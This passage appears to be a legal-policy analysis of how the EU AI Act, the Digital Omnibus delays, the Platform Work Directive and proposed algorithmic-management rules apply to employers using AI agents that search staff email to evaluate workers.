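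A provider also could not avoid the rules by dividing the work among several agents. The European Commission would assess agents that together serve a high-risk purpose as a single system, for example if one searches the mail, another summarises each employee's messages and a third drafts appraisals.

The draft excludes some tools that read email from the high-risk category. For example, a program that warns a sender about a wrong recipient is excluded if it alerts only the sender, but it could become high-risk if it also alerted the sender's manager.

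A more troubling exclusion in the draft covers systems that an employer uses only to protect its property, or only for medical or safety purposes. An employer might claim this exclusion for an agent that searches everyone's mail for leaked trade secrets, which is among the most intrusive uses of an agent. The claim is doubtful because the draft elsewhere treats "employee risk profiling" as an evaluation of behaviour. An employer that disciplines someone because of a match would also struggle to argue that it uses the agent only to protect assets.

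### What a general assistant is for

These rules depend on a system's intended purpose, which the Act defines as the use the provider specifies in its instructions, sales materials and technical documentation. A manager's prompt doesn't change that purpose, so an assistant sold for drafting and searching is not automatically high-risk just because a manager can ask it to rank the team. German and Italian laws on monitoring tools, by contrast, depend on what a tool makes possible.

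The draft makes it much harder for a vendor to avoid the high-risk rules this way. If a vendor presents its system as useful for almost anything and doesn't consistently exclude high-risk uses, the European Commission would treat those uses as part of the intended purpose, particularly where they are feasible and reasonably foreseeable. Excluding them in the terms of service would not be enough if the vendor's advertising showed managers using the system to compare their staff.

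The law firm DLA Piper (2026) puts more of the responsibility on the customer. It argues that the user of a tool such as Copilot or ChatGPT defines its intended purpose by choosing the specific use, and may then have to meet a provider's obligations. This is hard to reconcile with the Act, which defines intended purpose as the use the provider intends. But a customer can become a provider by changing that purpose, so employers should take the warning seriously.

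Vendors will probably respond to the draft by stating throughout their materials that their products are not intended for evaluating staff, since few would want high-risk duties for an assistant that most customers use to edit their writing. Microsoft could cite its Workplace Harms filter as evidence that its exclusion is sincere. An employer that ignored such an exclusion would then be responsible for the consequences.

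### When an employer becomes a provider

Under Article 25(1), a deployer or other third party takes on a provider's duties if it puts its own name on a high-risk system already on the market, substantially modifies such a system, or changes the intended purpose of another system so that that system becomes high-risk. The last condition expressly covers general-purpose AI.

The Act doesn't specify how much use amounts to a change of purpose, and the Commission is preparing separate guidelines on Article 25. For now, the table gives a cautious reading for the firm of 400.

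| What happens | Likely result under the AI Act |
|---|---|
| A manager asks a general assistant why a project is late | The firm remains a deployer |
| A manager once asks it to rank the team | Probably misuse by one manager, and the firm remains a deployer |
| The firm tells all managers to use such rankings in appraisals | The firm probably becomes a provider |
| The firm builds its own agent to score how quickly staff answer email | The firm is a provider from the start |
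| The firm buys an agent that its vendor sells for evaluating staff | The vendor is the provider and the firm a deployer |

The difficult cases lie between the second and third rows. Suppose 30 managers each ask for a ranking every few weeks. Together they evaluate staff systematically, although nobody at the firm decided that they should. If the firm could see this in the activity logs and let it continue, it would struggle to argue that the purpose had not changed.

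A provider of a high-risk system must manage its risks, write technical documentation, test its accuracy, design it so that people can oversee it, and assess whether it conforms to the Act. A firm of 400 people would find it very hard to do this for a language model it rents. Article 25(2) requires the original provider to supply information and technical access, unless it clearly specified that customers must not turn its system into a high-risk one. In that case, the firm would lack the documents it needs. For most employers, the practical answer is to keep general assistants out of appraisals.

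### What workers must learn, and from when

Before an employer uses a high-risk system at work, Article 26(7) requires the employer to tell workers' representatives and the affected workers that they will be subject to it. Where national law has a procedure for informing workers, the employer follows it. The article gives workers no right to negotiate or refuse, so it adds little for a German works council. It matters more in workplaces without representatives, because the employer must still tell each affected worker.

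If an agent evaluates staff from company-wide mail, the affected workers would include people who have never used it, such as the engineer. Article 26(7) would entitle the engineer to know that the firm uses the system, but not what the agent had concluded.

Article 26(6) also requires deployers to keep the system's automatic logs for at least six months, unless other law, especially data protection law, provides otherwise. Italian employers can normally keep email metadata for only about 21 days, so they would have to work out how both rules apply to a log of the messages an agent has retrieved.

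These duties were due to start on 2 August 2026. The Digital Omnibus on AI, an amending EU regulation that took effect on 27 July, postponed them, according to Cooley's *Digital AI Omnibus delays key deadlines, introduces new rules*. Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published* gives the new dates for high-risk systems.

| Rule | Original date | Current date |
|---|---|---|
| Ban on emotion recognition at work | 2 February 2025 | Already applies |
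| Duties for high-risk systems in Annex III, including those for employment | 2 August 2026 | 2 December 2027 |
| Duties for high-risk AI in regulated products | 2 August 2027 | 2 August 2028 |

For almost another year, therefore, Article 26(7) does not require an employer to inform anyone that it is running an agent designed to evaluate staff. The employer must still give notice under the GDPR and follow national rules on consulting employees.

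Under Article 111(2), the high-risk rules generally apply to systems put on the market before December 2027 only if their design later changes significantly. A vendor might therefore hurry to release an appraisal agent before that date. To stay exempt, it would have to leave the design largely unchanged, which is difficult for a product whose language model changes every few months. The Act doesn't settle whether replacing the model is a significant change in design. Providers and deployers of systems intended for public authorities must comply by August 2030 even if the design hasn't changed significantly.

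### Stricter rules for platform workers

The EU has a stricter law for people who find work through digital platforms, such as couriers and drivers. Article 7 of the 2024 Platform Work Directive bars platforms from using automated monitoring or decision-making systems to process personal data about a worker's emotional or psychological state, or about private conversations, including those with other platform workers and their representatives. Platforms also may not use these systems to infer a worker's health or predict whether workers will exercise rights such as joining a union.

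These bans apply whether or not biometric data is involved and whatever the vendor intended. If the engineer were a courier who had mentioned medical treatment to another courier in the platform's chat, the platform could not lawfully use an agent to search that conversation for the cause of late deliveries. The platform would break the rule by processing the message, even if the agent drew no conclusion from it.

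Member states had until 2 December 2026 to write the directive into national law. The Brussels Times' *EU pushes nations to redefine gig workers' status with sweeping new directive* (2026) reports that the Commission urged them that day to act "swiftly, fully and effectively". Two days earlier, Human Rights Watch had called on governments to act urgently (*EU*, 2026). The delay matters to couriers because workers generally can't enforce a directive against a private company until it becomes national law.

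Copying Article 7 word for word into a law for offices would cause problems. A delivery platform can separate the couriers' chat from messages about orders, but one office email may contain both a question about parts and a remark about a hospital visit. Software can't recognise the remark as private without processing it. A literal ban might stop employers from offering any cross-mailbox search that managers could use to assess staff. That might be appropriate for a permanent index of everyone's mail, but it would be excessive for a search of one project's correspondence. Lawmakers could instead require employers to keep private channels out of the index, and forbid agents to retain or use private details they find elsewhere.

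### The proposal for a law covering all workers

The European Parliament has asked for EU rules on *algorithmic management*, the use of automated systems to monitor or assess workers or make decisions about them. According to Inside Privacy's *Algorithmic Management*, a Commission study of March 2025 found that existing EU law leaves some of the risks unaddressed. The European Parliament's *Digitalisation, artificial intelligence and algorithmic management in the workplace* (2025) records the vote of 17 December 2025 as 451 to 45, with 153 abstentions. The recommendations include bans similar to those in Article 7, covering workers' emotional states and private communications.

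The request was slightly weaker than its supporters had wanted because the centre-right EPP group had the word "legislative" removed before "proposal", according to Agence Europe's *European Parliament called on European Commission for a 'proposal'*. Only the Commission can formally propose most EU laws. The Commission repeated its commitment to respond to such requests with a legislative act, but said this depended on consulting employers' organisations and unions, in a reply quoted in Agence Europe's *Algorithmic management at work, European Commission keeps its intentions vague*.

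Those consultations concerned a wider Quality Jobs Act. In July 2026, the Parliament's research service (EPRS, 2026) listed algorithmic management and AI at work among five areas the Commission was considering, but noted that the Commission might not propose new measures in all of them. By the end of November, new rules on algorithmic management looked more likely. Aloisi and De Stefano (2026), in *Algorithmic Bosses Need Workers at the Negotiating Table*, report that Commission Executive Vice-President Roxana Mînzatu hoped the Commission would adopt the proposal in early December, with a chapter on the subject.

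Even then, Parliament and the member states' governments would have to agree on a text. The Commission proposed the Platform Work Directive in December 2021, and the deadline for national laws came five years later. A directive on the same timetable would protect office workers from the end of 2031.

Unions want binding rules sooner. industriAll Europe, which represents unions in manufacturing, mining and energy, reports that unions are seeing automated dismissals, invasive surveillance and more intense work. The European Trade Union Confederation wants the Quality Jobs Act to include binding legislation on AI at work.

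The labour law scholars Aloisi and De Stefano argue that privacy law can't protect workers on its own, because an employer can comply with the GDPR and still set unreasonable targets. They want employers to assess a system's risks before and during its use, and workers to have a right to independent human review. They would also ban intrusive surveillance and make employers suspend harmful systems. They want collective bargaining to cover a system's design as well, because telling workers about it shortly before installation gives them no real influence. Article 26(7) of the AI Act doesn't require such bargaining.

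They also cite an October survey in which 42% of small, medium-sized and mid-cap companies in the EU already used AI or algorithmic management, and 36% listed performance monitoring as a current use. The survey doesn't show how many of these companies use agents that read mail, but it suggests that algorithmic management isn't a problem only for couriers.

Industry groups have opposed the idea. Before the vote, Germany's digital industry association, Bitkom, published *Algorithmic Management Workplace*, which urged Parliament to reject the report. Employers can reasonably object that the GDPR, the AI Act and national labour law already overlap, and that the EU should see how the AI Act's high-risk rules work before adding more. The cost of another assessment would burden smaller companies most. EPRS also questions whether the new measures would work without adding administrative burdens.

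Postponing the high-risk rules weakens the argument for waiting, because nobody will learn much about their effects before 2028. The rules also wouldn't apply to a general assistant whose provider has excluded staff evaluation, until someone changes its purpose. The employers' concern about cost is better founded. A new law could partly address it by accepting an existing DPIA that covers the same risks, and by requiring no further assessment for an agent that only books rooms.

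Consultation may also burden employers less than they fear. Aloisi and De Stefano cite an OECD experiment in three German firms, where consulting workers preserved the productivity gains from new technology and improved job quality. Three firms are too few to prove the point, and works councils are well established in Germany.

Article 2(11) of the AI Act lets member states keep or adopt laws that protect workers better than the Act does when employers use AI, and encourage or allow collective agreements that do the same. A national parliament could forbid employers to assess their staff's moods from email without waiting for new EU legislation, and a union could negotiate the same rule for a single company.
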